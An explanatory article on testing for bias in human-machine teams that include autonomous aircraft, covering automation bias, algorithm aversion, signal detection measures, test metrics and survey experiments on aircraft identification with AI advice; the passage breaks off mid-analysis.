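# Testing for bias in human-machine systems that include autonomous aircraft

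## What is being tested, and what counts as a bias

An autonomous aircraft has onboard software that chooses and carries out its manoeuvres for at least part of a flight, while people direct or supervise it. Together they form a human-machine team, in which one or more people and one or more automated systems share a task and depend on each other's output. Both the people and the software make mistakes, and some of their mistakes follow a pattern. Operators may rely on the automation too much or too little, and the automation may make errors mainly in certain conditions or mainly in one direction. Testing for bias means looking for these patterns before the aircraft enters service, especially cases where human and software patterns combine.

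### A pilot and an uncrewed jet

In October 2026 the pilot of an F-22, a single-seat fighter, directed an uncrewed jet, the YFQ-44A, from the air. According to Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, the pilot gave high-level directives, which the jet's onboard software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks in real time. Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* notes that the Air Force has not disclosed the manoeuvres, so we can only guess at the directives, but one might be "search the airspace ahead of me". The pilot would decide that the search is worth making, and the software would choose the heading, speed and turns and send back what the sensors detect.

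Engineers distinguish two ways of keeping a person in charge of an autonomous aircraft. A person "in the loop" approves every action before it happens, while a person "on the loop" supervises and steps in when necessary. New Atlas' *Skunk Works makes history* uses this distinction to describe a November 2025 flight in which Lockheed Martin had an F-22 pilot command a drone while on the loop. The difference matters a lot for bias, because someone who approves every action has to at least look at each one, whereas a supervisor has to notice unprompted that something needs attention, in this case while flying a fighter. The arrangement can also vary by task within one flight. After a live-fire test in July 2026, the U.S. Air Force stressed that people keep oversight of weapon release.

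The YFQ-44A belongs to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, through which the US Air Force is buying uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed fighters and extend their reach. In September 2026, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink set a goal of having at least 500 in service by 2032 (Military Times, *Vengeance and Fury*, 2026), on the way to a fleet of about 1,000. Meeting these targets depends on money that Congress has yet to approve, according to MeriTalk's *Air Force Plans to Field 1,000 Autonomous Aircraft by 2032*.

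The U.S. Air Force buys the programme's autonomy software separately from the airframe, from a pool of six vendors, and wants to be able to move any vendor's software from one type of aircraft to another, according to *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. This complicates testing a human-machine team, because the software can change while the aircraft looks the same. A pilot who has learned where one vendor's software tends to go wrong may have learned little about another's, and test results for a team using one vendor's software may not apply to a team using another's.

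Civil operators work differently. In a delivery service, for example, one supervisor at a ground station might watch six small drones fly planned routes. Each drone holds its own course and steers around obstacles. The supervisor sees a map, some status indicators and an occasional alert that another aircraft is close to one of the drones. Nobody can watch six flights closely at once, so the supervisor depends on the software to show where to look. The supervisor is short of attention because of the number of drones, not because of a second job like the F-22 pilot's.

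### Automation, autonomy and advice

Automated software carries out a task that its designers laid out in advance, while autonomous software also selects what to do next in circumstances that nobody scripted. *The testing and explainability challenge facing human-machine teaming*, by Julie Obenauer Motley for Brookings, describes MAGIC CARPET, a system that helps US Navy pilots land on aircraft carriers. It makes the hundreds of small corrections that a landing needs while the pilot holds the flight path. MAGIC CARPET is automated rather than autonomous because it does not decide where or whether to land.

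The line between the two is blurry, so the people who write test policy have to choose where to draw it. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers military systems that act physically and independently, using artificial intelligence to make decisions, whether through machine learning or complex programmed rules. It excludes automatic systems without complex rules, the automation of single tasks in a human-operated vehicle, and decision aids that do not physically act. A decision aid is software that gives an operator an alarm, an identification or a recommendation, which the operator may accept or reject.

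That last exclusion doesn't suit the study of bias, though it makes sense for sorting manuals. An autonomous jet whose software marks a distant aircraft as hostile on the pilot's display is working as a decision aid, and whether the pilot accepts the label reflects his or her trust. So the study of bias in these teams has to cover both the software that flies and the software that advises, even where they run on the same computer.

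### Developmental and operational testing

Developmental testing is done while a system is being built, to find faults and check the system against its specifications. Operational testing has typical users work with the system under realistic conditions, to determine whether it is fit for its task. For example, a developmental test could check whether a drone holds altitude to within the specified number of metres, while an operational test could check whether a tired supervisor with five other drones to watch notices when it stops doing so.

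The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires operational testers of systems that contain artificial intelligence to examine the trained model, its interaction with the system's other components, the human-machine team, and the system as a whole. The manual also calls for an independent set of test data that shares no examples with the training data and that the developers never see. This set should include cases unlike those in training, where a bias in the software is most likely to appear. The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, or to generative AI, but the department plans to extend it to both when test procedures for them mature.

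A bias that arises between operator and machine shows up most naturally in operational testing, because only then do typical users work with the finished system. By that stage, changing the software or the display is expensive. The Air Force has started to bring operators in sooner. The U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes operators flying sorties with the YFQ-44A alongside the service's test wing to work out tactics and procedures. These early sorties could also expose misplaced trust, but only if someone measures it, and the tools for that are weak. The Department of Defense lists this among the difficulties facing developmental testers, describing its models and measures of human-autonomy teaming as "not yet comprehensive or mature".

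### Bias as systematic error

In testing, bias means systematic error, as opposed to random error, and does not imply prejudice as it does in everyday speech. Suppose two decision aids each misidentify one aircraft in ten. The first makes mistakes with all kinds of aircraft and at all hours of the day. The second makes nearly all of its mistakes at dusk, or nearly all of its mistakes are friendly aircraft identified as hostile. Their average scores are identical, but only the second aid is biased. Random errors tend to even out over many trials, but systematic errors do not, although more trials make the pattern easier to see.

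Calling a human decision biased requires a standard for what the person should have decided. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes decision bias as a preference for certain information or options that is considered irrational. It also notes that critics since the 1950s, including Herbert Simon, have objected that people are only approximately rational, and that the familiar lists of biases mostly describe how far decisions fall short of an ideal without explaining how people reach them. A pilot who accepts a wrong identification from a usually reliable aid, with no other information to go on, has made a reasonable decision. The error counts as bias only if other information was available that should have changed the decision, so a test has to record what the operator could have known as well as what the operator did.

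### Bias in the operator

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's advice, or on its lack of warnings, when other available information shows the system is wrong. It produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice. For example, a pilot sends an uncrewed jet after an aircraft that the software has marked as hostile, even though a radio call has just identified it as friendly. An omission error is failing to act because the automation gave no warning. For example, a supervisor does nothing when the map shows a delivery drone drifting off its route, because no alert has sounded.

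Researchers call the ordinary behaviours behind these errors compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting as the aid advises when it raises an alarm. Reliance is refraining from action or checking while the aid is silent. Neither is a fault, and an operator who refused both would get no use out of the aid. The distinction matters because an operator can have too much of one and too little of the other, for instance by dismissing alarms while taking silence as proof that all is well.

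Algorithm aversion, the opposite of over-reliance, is the tendency to reject correct automated advice. A pilot who overrules correct identifications makes avoidable errors, as does one who accepts wrong ones. Designers hope for calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the automation's actual reliability in the current conditions. For example, an operator who expects an aid to be right nine times in ten in all weather may be correct about its average reliability but still trust it far too much in fog.

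An operator who supervises several automated systems may judge them as one, so that one unreliable system lowers trust in the reliable ones. This is called system-wide trust, or the pull-down effect. For example, if one of six drones keeps raising false alerts, the operator may start to doubt the other five and spend time checking them instead of dealing with the faulty one. Some of this doubt is sensible, because drones that run the same software may share the same fault. It becomes a bias when the operator doubts the other drones despite having evidence that they are reliable.

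### Bias in the automation

Software fails more often in some conditions than in others. In the Brookings commentary, Motley imagines an operator who hears that her machine teammate is 90 per cent accurate. A vision system could average 90 per cent by doing very well in clear air and failing every time in poor visibility, if most of the test took place in clear air. But the operator would naturally expect it to fail about one time in ten whenever she uses it.

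Much of this unevenness comes from the data. Software trained in one environment may behave the same way in another where that behaviour doesn't suit. The National Academies committee gives the example of a system trained on one adversary's tactics that does poorly against a different adversary. Labels can also be wrong. The committee cites Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, who found an average labelling error rate of 3.4 per cent across ten commonly used datasets. Designers' choices of algorithm and settings can also introduce bias. The committee knew of no accepted practice for judging how much, and thought that users would often be unaware of the resulting biases.

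Error bias, a separate kind of bias, is an imperfect aid's tendency towards either false alarms or misses. Designers choose it to some extent, for example when they set the threshold at which an aid warns of nearby aircraft. A lower threshold catches more real conflicts but interrupts the operator with more false alarms. Since a missed collision is far worse than a needless alert, a designer may reasonably accept many false alarms. The operator may then learn to discount the alarm because it is usually false.

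### Bias in the pair

The National Academies committee concluded from the research it reviewed that people overseeing an automated system tend to start from the machine's recommendation and then gather information for or against it. The operator's judgement therefore depends partly on the software's, and when the software is wrong, the operator becomes more likely to be wrong too. Organisations often put a person in charge of an automated system on the theory that two checks are better than one. The theory would hold if the two erred independently. Software and an operator that were each wrong one time in ten would then both be wrong on the same case only one time in a hundred.

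An invented example shows how this affects a test. Suppose testers present 1,000 aircraft for identification, 900 in clear air and 100 in haze. The software identifies every aircraft correctly in clear air and none in haze. The operator, working alone, is right in 95 per cent of the clear cases and 80 per cent of the hazy ones. When they work together, the operator learns in clear air that the software is dependable, follows it in every clear case, and makes an independent check in only a quarter of the hazy ones.

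| Correct identifications | Clear air (900) | Haze (100) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Operator alone | 855 | 80 | 935 |
| Team | 900 | 20 | 920 |

If the pass mark is 90 per cent overall, the software and the operator both pass when tested separately. A careful tester who split the software's score by weather would see that it does poorly in haze, but might expect the operator, who alone gets 80 out of 100 hazy cases right, to compensate. Together they get only 20 right. The separate tests could not have revealed this, because the software was tested without an operator and the operator without misleading advice. Even a test of the whole team would miss the problem if the testers looked only at the overall score, which is 92 per cent and so above the pass mark.

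The opposite failure is also possible. If the software were excellent in haze but the operator had started ignoring it after a run of false alarms, the team would do no better in service than the operator alone, despite the software's good score. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, says more generally that technical measures of a module or a system may not reflect its performance in operation.

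In 2022, the National Academies committee noted that nobody had yet shown that AI reduces or eliminates human decision bias in complex real-world settings, though people often assume it will. Software has improved a great deal since then, but greater accuracy mainly changes how often an operator receives wrong advice. How the operator responds to wrong advice is a separate question, and it becomes harder to test as the software improves, because an ordinary trial will then contain very few cases in which the advice is wrong and the operator has the means to know it.

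## How bias is turned into a number

A test for bias has to measure separately how well an operator or software can tell hostile aircraft from others, and how readily they call an aircraft hostile when the evidence is unclear. A percentage of correct answers combines the two, but signal detection theory measures each separately. The theory applies to any task with two possible states of the world and two possible answers, so testers can use the same calculations for the software, the operator and the two working together.

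### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose a decision aid examines 1,000 images from an uncrewed jet's camera, 100 of which show a hostile aircraft. The aid either raises an alarm or stays silent on each image. An alarm is a hit if the image shows a hostile aircraft and a false alarm if it does not. Silence is a miss if the image shows a hostile aircraft and a correct rejection if it does not. The aid raises an alarm on 90 of the 100 images that show a hostile aircraft, so its hit rate (H) is 90 per cent. It also raises an alarm on 90 of the other 900, so its false-alarm rate (F) is 10 per cent.

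The aid gets 900 of the 1,000 images right, but only half of its alarms (90 out of 180) are right, because it has nine times as many chances to raise a false alarm as to score a hit.

The theory assumes that the aid gives each image a score for how much it looks like a hostile aircraft, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold called the criterion. Hostile images score higher on average, but a friendly jet at an awkward angle may outscore a hostile one half hidden by cloud. On a graph, the scores form two overlapping bell curves, one for hostile images and one for the rest.

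Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. z(0.50) is 0, because half the curve lies below its middle, and z(0.90) is 1.28, because 90 per cent lies below a point 1.28 standard deviations above the middle. The aid's d′ is therefore 1.28 − (−1.28), or about 2.56. An aid with a d′ of 0 could not tell hostile aircraft from others at all.

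The position of the criterion, written c, is its distance from the point midway between the two curves:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

For this aid c is 0, so it has no error bias in either direction. A negative c means a bias towards raising alarms, and a positive c means a bias towards staying silent.

*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) points out that most common measures of performance, including the hit rate on its own and the percentage correct, mix sensitivity with criterion. For example, factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. This is usually because they have become less willing to call an item faulty, which is a change of criterion, rather than because they are tired and see less well, which is a loss of sensitivity. A remedy that suits one cause fails with the other. If a drone supervisor misses more conflicts late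 in a shift, testers need to measure sensitivity and criterion separately to know whether to shorten the shift or change the instructions.

### Moving the threshold

Designers can move an aid's threshold without changing how well it tells aircraft apart. The table keeps d′ at 2.56 and changes only the threshold.

| Threshold | c | Hits (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) | Alarms that are right | Images judged correctly |
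|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.77 | 98 | 275 | 26% | 72% |
| Neutral | 0 | 90 | 90 | 50% | 90% |
| High | +0.77 | 69 | 18 | 79% | 95% |

With the low threshold, the aid catches 98 per cent of hostile images, but its false-alarm rate is about 30 per cent and roughly three in four of its alarms are wrong. The high threshold cuts the false-alarm rate to 2 per cent, and most alarms are then right, but the aid catches only about 70 per cent of hostile images.

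The last column is a poor guide to which of these aids to buy. The aid with the high threshold scores best, although it misses 31 hostile aircraft, because few of the images show hostile aircraft and it is nearly always right about the rest. An aid that never raised an alarm would score 90 per cent, the same as the neutral aid.

The share of alarms that are right also depends on how common hostile aircraft are. If only 10 of the 1,000 images showed hostile aircraft, the neutral aid would score 9 hits and 99 false alarms, so only one alarm in twelve would be right. If 500 did, nine alarms in ten would be right, even though the aid's d′ and c would be the same. Testers of human-machine teams tend to fill trials with hostile aircraft, because otherwise they have to wait a long time for enough cases. Operators in such a trial learn that alarms are usually right. In service, where hostile aircraft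 are rarer, alarms from the same aid are usually wrong, and the operators may not behave as they did in the trial.

### Where the threshold ought to be

The best threshold depends on the base rate (the proportion of cases that are hostile) and on how bad each kind of error is. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* illustrates the second factor with someone who looks out of the window each morning to decide whether to cycle or drive to work. Driving on a dry day is a false alarm, and cycling in the rain is a miss. The two errors are not equally bad, and someone who hates getting wet will sensibly drive whenever the sky looks doubtful.

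To calculate the best threshold, one needs a quantity called β. It is the height of the hostile curve at the threshold divided by the height of the other curve at the same point, or how many times more likely a borderline score is to come from a hostile image than from another image. The expected cost of errors is lowest when

β = (non-hostile cases ÷ hostile cases) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

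where each cost is the difference between getting that case wrong and getting it right. The formulas in Stanislaw and Todorov's paper also give a link to the criterion: the natural logarithm of β equals d′ × c.

In the example, there are nine non-hostile images for each hostile one. If both errors are equally harmful, the best β is 9 and the best c is about 0.86. The aid would then catch 66 of the 100 hostile images and raise about 15 false alarms. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the two ratios cancel and the neutral threshold is best. The low threshold in the table makes sense only if a miss is about 65 times as harmful.

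So an aid can lean one way and still be well designed, but not if it leans further than the consequences of its errors justify. A tester can judge this only if someone has stated how serious each kind of error is, which may differ between uses of the same sensor. A false alarm wastes a few seconds if it only prompts a pilot to look again, but it may kill a friendly crew if it starts an attack. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021), a study of people searching sonar images for mines, notes that designers of automated target recognition usually choose a low threshold to reduce the risk of missing a target.

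That choice assumes the operator responds to every alarm in the same way, however many are false. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reviews simulator studies in which drivers complied less with collision warnings that were prone to false alarms, and others in which compliance hardly changed. If operators start to ignore a low-threshold aid, they will also ignore some of its extra hits, so the best threshold for the team is higher than for the software alone.

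The calculations assume that both sets of scores follow bell curves and that the curves are equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the second assumption especially doubtful in some tasks. If the widths differ, d′ changes when the threshold moves, and a tester could mistake a more cautious operator for a less perceptive one. Testers cannot check the widths from yes-or-no answers, but they can from ratings, because an operator who rates each image on a scale from "certainly friendly" to "certainly hostile" in effect applies several thresholds at once. The check is even easier with software if the tester can access the scores behind the alarms and try any threshold afterwards.

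An operator who catches all 20 hostile aircraft in a trial has a hit rate of 100 per cent, for which z is infinite. One common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the total each is divided by. A score of 20 out of 20 then becomes 20.5 out of 21, or 97.6 per cent. An operator who catches 100 out of 100 gets 99.5 per cent, and therefore a higher d′, only because the trial included more aircraft. Testers should therefore compare corrected scores only between trials with similar numbers of aircraft.

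### When an operator checks the aid

The neutral aid misses 10 of the 100 hostile images. Suppose that an operator also looks at every image, accepts all the correct alarms, and misses 20 per cent of hostile aircraft when working without an aid. If the operator looks just as carefully when the aid is silent, and finds the 10 images no harder than the rest, 2 hostile aircraft go undetected. A second operator, who takes silence as a sign that all is well, misses 80 per cent of what the aid passes over and leaves 8 undetected. The general rule is:

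team misses = machine misses × P(operator misses | machine missed)

The last term is the probability that the operator misses a hostile aircraft given that the machine has missed it. Testing the operator and the machine separately cannot measure this probability. In the earlier example of haze, separate tests would produce the 10 and 20 per cent figures but not the 80 per cent figure.

The second operator's team misses 8 hostile aircraft, fewer than the aid alone (10) or the operator alone (20). A tester who compared only the totals might be satisfied with the fall from 20 to 8 and overlook that over-reliance has removed most of the benefit of having the operator check the aid. With the high threshold, the aid misses 31 hostile aircraft, and an operator who misses 80 per cent of those leaves about 25 undetected, more than the same person would miss without the aid.

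An 80 per cent miss rate does not by itself prove automation bias. The 10 images that the aid missed may show aircraft that are small or in haze, and a careful person might miss many of them too. Testers can check this by showing the same 10 images to similar operators who have no aid. If those operators miss 5, then the difficulty of the images accounts for 5 of the 8 aircraft that the aided operators missed, and the aid's failure to flag the aircraft accounts for the other 3. Better training in monitoring might help operators find those 3, but they need a better sensor to find the other 5.

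The rule also assumes that the operator accepts every correct alarm. If the operator rejects some, the sum needs a second term, machine hits × P(operator rejects | machine hit), which can easily be larger than the first. For example, an operator who has grown used to false alarms and rejects 10 per cent of the 90 correct ones misses 9 aircraft that the aid had found, compared with the 8 missed by trusting the aid when it gave no alarm. One person can make both errors in the same hour, and the team then misses 17 aircraft in total.

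False alarms work the same way. The neutral aid raises 90, and if the operator accepts 30 per cent of them, the team wrongly identifies 27 aircraft as hostile, in addition to any errors the operator makes unprompted. There is direct evidence from medicine that the operator's errors are not independent of the aid's. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, people searching medical images for cancer raised more false alarms when computer prompts were incorrect than when there were no prompts. Stressing the benefits of the prompts to some participants and the drawbacks to others made no detectable difference to the false alarms.

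### Counting opportunities

The second operator's 8 undetected aircraft can look trivial or alarming, depending on which total the tester divides by. They are 0.8 per cent of all 1,000 images, about 1 per cent of the 820 images on which the aid gave no alert, 8 per cent of the hostile images, and 80 per cent of the hostile images that the aid missed. Only the last figure describes how the operator behaves when the aid fails. The others also depend on how often the aid fails, so better software would lower them even if the operator stopped looking.

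Every measure of behaviour therefore needs its own denominator, which is the number of opportunities to behave in that way.

| Measure | What the tester counts | Opportunities |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Alarms on which the operator acts | All alarms |
| Commission errors | False alarms on which the operator acts | False alarms that other information contradicted |
| Reliance | Silences that the operator accepts | All silences |
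| Omission errors | Machine misses that the operator also misses | Machine misses that other information revealed |
| Harmful switching | Right answers changed to wrong ones after advice | Cases with a right first answer and wrong advice |
| Algorithm aversion | Wrong answers kept despite correct advice | Cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice |
| Checking | Occasions on which the operator looks at the raw data | Occasions on which raw data were available |

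In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology professionals estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again at least two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, a threshold used in genetic testing. In 38 of the 560 assisted judgements, someone who had been right at first followed wrong advice to a wrong answer. The paper reports this as an automation bias rate of about 7 per cent.

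But that error is possible only when the first answer is correct and the advice is wrong, and most of the 560 judgements may not have met both conditions. If 140 did, for example, the error rate among them would be 27 per cent. The participants followed the software across the threshold only 67 times, and 38 of those changes were for the worse. Rosbach and colleagues note that their 7 per cent is close to the 6 to 11 per cent found in other medical fields, but such rates are hard to compare because each depends on how often the software in that study was wrong. Some of the 38 changes might also have happened without advice, since people do not always give the same answer twice.

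A count of errors also leaves out their size. In the same experiment, harmful switching occurred 19 times both with and without a ten-second limit, but the wrong answers were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the limit and 19 without it. For judgements on a scale, researchers can measure the influence of advice with the weight of advice, which is the change in a person's estimate divided by the gap between the first estimate and the advice. A pilot who first estimates that an aircraft is 40 kilometres away, sees 60 on the display and settles on 50 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. This is a bias only if the advice did not deserve that much weight, so testers should calculate the weight separately for good and bad advice.

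*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* calculated compliance as the share of bags that participants rejected when the aid reported a target, and reliance as the share they accepted when the aid cleared the bag. The denominators are right, but these rates measure agreement, and people can agree with an aid that they are ignoring. If the operator with a 20 per cent miss rate also had a 10 per cent false-alarm rate and could not see the aid's output at all, they would still call 81 of the 180 images that the aid flagged hostile (45 per cent compliance) and 731 of the 820 that it cleared harmless (89 per cent reliance).

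The remedy is to measure the same people without the aid first. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* does this with the criterion c. Participants made one block of decisions unaided and another with a red or green cue on each decision. Compliance was the shift in their criterion after a red cue, and reliance was the shift after a green one. An operator who ignores the aid shows no shift, however often the two agree. However, calculating c after green cues requires enough targets among the green-cued items, and a good aid leaves very few (10 in the 1,000-image example).

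Checking is easier to observe because an operator either looks at the raw data or does not on every image, not only on the few where the aid is wrong. However, according to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, researchers have often defined complacency as missing an automation error or responding to it too slowly. Under that definition, an operator who never checks but meets no failures would not count as complacent. Counting checks would reveal the habit within minutes. This method requires a standard for how often a person should check, since someone who checked everything would gain little from the aid. It also cannot show whether an operator who opens the camera view and glances at it has noticed the aircraft.

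### Asking operators about trust

Questionnaires take less effort than these other measures. In the baggage study, participants rated 12 statements, such as "The system is reliable", on a seven-point scale. In the study that used red and green cues, participants answered a single question about trust after a block of decisions. Such ratings can show that operators dislike an aid before they have a chance to misuse it and, together with interviews, can help explain why.

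Trust ratings measure an attitude, which is only one cause of behaviour. A pilot may follow an aid they distrust because there is no time to check it, or check every identification from an aid they trust because the rules require it. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* argues for defining compliance and reliance by observable behaviour alone, without assuming that trust causes it. In simulators, too, ratings and behaviour have sometimes diverged.

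A single rating also averages over the differences that a test for bias is meant to detect. A rating of six out of seven could come from an operator who trusts the aid equally in all weather, or from one who trusts it completely in clear air and hardly at all in haze. If the aid fails in haze, the first operator's trust is dangerous there, while the second's matches the aid's reliability. A general question about trust also can't distinguish trust in the aid's alarms from trust that all is well when it gives none. Asking separately about each condition and each kind of output would help, though operators still might not do what they say.

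### Choosing measures for a whole team

Testers need a way to choose among the many measures available. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, proposed one for the Pentagon's operational testing office. *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021) sorts measures into three groups. Capability covers what the team brings to the test, such as training, sensors and stored knowledge of the mission. Interaction covers how its members work together during the mission, including how they share information, divide attention and correct each other. Performance covers the results.

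They argue that results alone are not enough, because a team can complete its mission despite a weakness that will matter next time. Their example is a search of a collapsed building, in which a drone finds survivors, a ground robot pulls them out and a medic treats them. Even if the team saves everyone, the drone may have searched in a poor order, or the robot's battery may have lasted only because the building was small.

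The framework's most useful idea for studying bias is that testers should assess the same functions in the human and the machine. If they test a pilot's attention and judgement, they should also test how the software processes information and reaches decisions.

| Function | In the operator | In the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the mission | Training and experience | Stored rules, targets and priorities |
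| Knowledge of the teammate | Understanding of what the machine can do | Data on the person's location, activity and health |
| Limited resources | Workload and fatigue | Power, memory and processing margins |
| Attitude to risk | Preference for a safe or risky choice | Risk tolerance set by the designers |
| Reliance | Dependence on the machine | Dependence on the person |

Reading across a row can reveal a mismatch that neither column shows alone. Wojton and colleagues note that designers can make a machine cautious or bold, and that its risk tolerance may then conflict with the commander's intent. In signal detection terms, the machine's criterion weighs misses against false alarms differently than the commander would.

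The framework also covers the operator's tendency to intervene. Wojton and colleagues cite research in which some intervention improved a team's performance but too much harmed it. A tester therefore needs to know how many overrides were correct before treating a high override rate as proof of either vigilance or algorithm aversion.

The framework is broad, but it does not measure the bias of the pair. It defines reliance as dependence on another agent to accomplish a goal, which does not separate acting on alarms from accepting silence. It allows for trust that is too high or too low, but gives no way to compare trust with the machine's actual reliability in each condition. It defines error rate as deviations from correct procedure relative to all tasks or total task time, so the second operator's 8 undetected aircraft would again be only 0.8 per cent. On this measure, the two operators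 in the image example would differ by only 6 errors in 1,000. The framework also lists errors for the human and for the machine, but has no measure of how often the two coincide.

Another problem is the framework's definition of a team. Wojton and colleagues count a machine as a teammate only if it pursues the same goal as the human, affects the situation and coordinates its actions. They class any other machine as a tool and consider existing measures good enough for people using tools. An aid that only labels images would probably count as a tool, yet its labels alone can produce every error described above.

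No other set of measures has become standard. *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* (Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues, 2018), a review that was one of IDA's main sources, found no agreed set of benchmarks. A later survey, *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), still describes standardised benchmarking as a need. *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) observes that testing has concentrated on the technology's performance and reliability rather than on how it fits together with its operators.

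A better log could supply most of the missing information. For each event, testers would need to record the true situation, the conditions, the machine's output, the other information available to the operator, whether the operator looked at it, and what the operator then did. From these entries they could calculate every rate in the table of opportunities except the two for changed answers, which also require the operator's judgement before the advice appeared. But an operator who has to commit to an answer first may rely on the advice less than one who sees it straight away.

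## Survey experiments on identifying aircraft with automated advice

Two survey experiments used pictures of aircraft to measure how advice changes people's answers. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, in 2022. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same task in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, where the US Army trains future officers, and compared them with people of similar age and education from the 2022 survey.

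### The task

Participants had to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They had a guide to three features: wing taper, wing tip shape and tail shape. They began with five practice trials, in which they saw the whole aircraft, had no time limit and learned immediately whether each answer was right.

Participants then completed ten timed trials, with either ten or seven seconds to answer. The first five pictures obscured the features only partly, so a careful participant could still match the aircraft to the guide. The last five were harder and could hide one feature completely, so participants could not be sure of the answer.

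After giving a first answer, the participant usually received a recommendation from a teammate, either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The participant also read either that this teammate had "undergone extensive testing and training" to identify aircraft in these conditions, or that it was still being tested and trained. The participant then saw a reminder of the first answer and could keep it or change it. In about one trial in nine, the team was out of reach, so the participant received no advice and the first answer was final.

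The researchers randomized the source of the advice, the note about testing and whether the advice was correct. The AI was therefore wrong about half the time, even when participants had read that it was thoroughly tested. Because there were only two possible answers, its advice was no more accurate than random guessing.

This design easily produces hundreds of wrong recommendations, but nobody would put such an inaccurate aid into service, and people may treat an accurate one differently. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera in which people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids of varying accuracy. Participants who could see that the AI was often wrong had good reason to stop following its advice. The experiments may therefore understate how often operators would follow a dependable aid on the rare occasions when it is wrong.

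Asking participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's recommendation may also lower the error rate. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) report in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* that people rely on AI more if they see its recommendation before forming a view.

### Background in AI

Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people's background in AI (their combined knowledge, familiarity and experience) increased. People with no background would distrust AI. People with a little would rely on it too much, because they would feel they understood it without knowing where it fails. This is a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a shallow grasp of a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People with a strong background would know when to check the AI's advice.

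To test this, they gave each person a score from 0 to 1, based on two quiz questions, how much the person had heard about AI, and their experience of programming and of everyday applications that use AI. With other factors held constant, the chance of changing an answer after advice from the AI was 20 per cent for people with the lowest scores, rose to a peak of 25 per cent as scores increased, then fell to 16 per cent for people with the highest scores.

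The curve has the predicted shape, but it doesn't measure automation bias because it includes every change of answer after AI advice, and half of that advice was right. Switching from a wrong answer to a right one raises the curve as much as the reverse. The fall at the upper end could mean that people who know AI well resist bad advice, that they resist all advice, or that their first answers were better. Few people were at that end, since only 25 of about 9,000 got both quiz questions right.

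An analysis in the appendix is more informative because it separates improvements from changes for the worse. Among people who had scored below 60 per cent in practice, about half of the changes prompted by the AI were improvements for those with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with a lot. If someone guessed at first and then accepted advice blindly, about half of their changes would be improvements, so the 70 per cent figure suggests some skill in choosing which advice to take, at least in this group.

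Horowitz and Kahn also predicted that people who were confident in their own ability would change their answers less often. They measured confidence by practice scores, which participants had been told. Those who got every practice trial wrong changed their answer after more than 25 per cent of AI recommendations, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score. This looks sensible, because people who can do the task need less help.

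### Cadets and the public

For the comparison with West Point, Kahn and colleagues selected the 702 people in the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They reasoned that officers under pressure to decide quickly might rely on AI, especially if they lacked the technical knowledge to see its limits. But the researchers also noted that cadets learn about military technology and AI whatever their main subject, and expect their lives to depend on such systems one day. Either way, Kahn and colleagues predicted that cadets would show less algorithm aversion than the public.

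Automation bias and algorithm aversion were measured using only the easier trials with AI advice, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Switching to a wrong recommendation counted as automation bias, and failing to switch to a correct one counted as algorithm aversion.

| | Public (702 people) | Cadets (236 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average practice score | 52% | 77% |
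| Trials in the analysis | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of wrong recommendations (regression estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |

Kahn and colleagues concluded that cadets are less prone to automation bias than the public but just as averse to correct advice. The arithmetic supports only the first conclusion.

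### What the percentages measure

Kahn and colleagues say their analysis covers trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the published totals are too large for that. At five easier trials each, 702 people completed 3,510 trials. The AI gave advice in about 45 per cent of trials, or roughly 1,580 of these, which is close to the published 1,592. The same calculation for the cadets gives about 520, against a published 516. The totals seem to cover every easier trial with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the participant.

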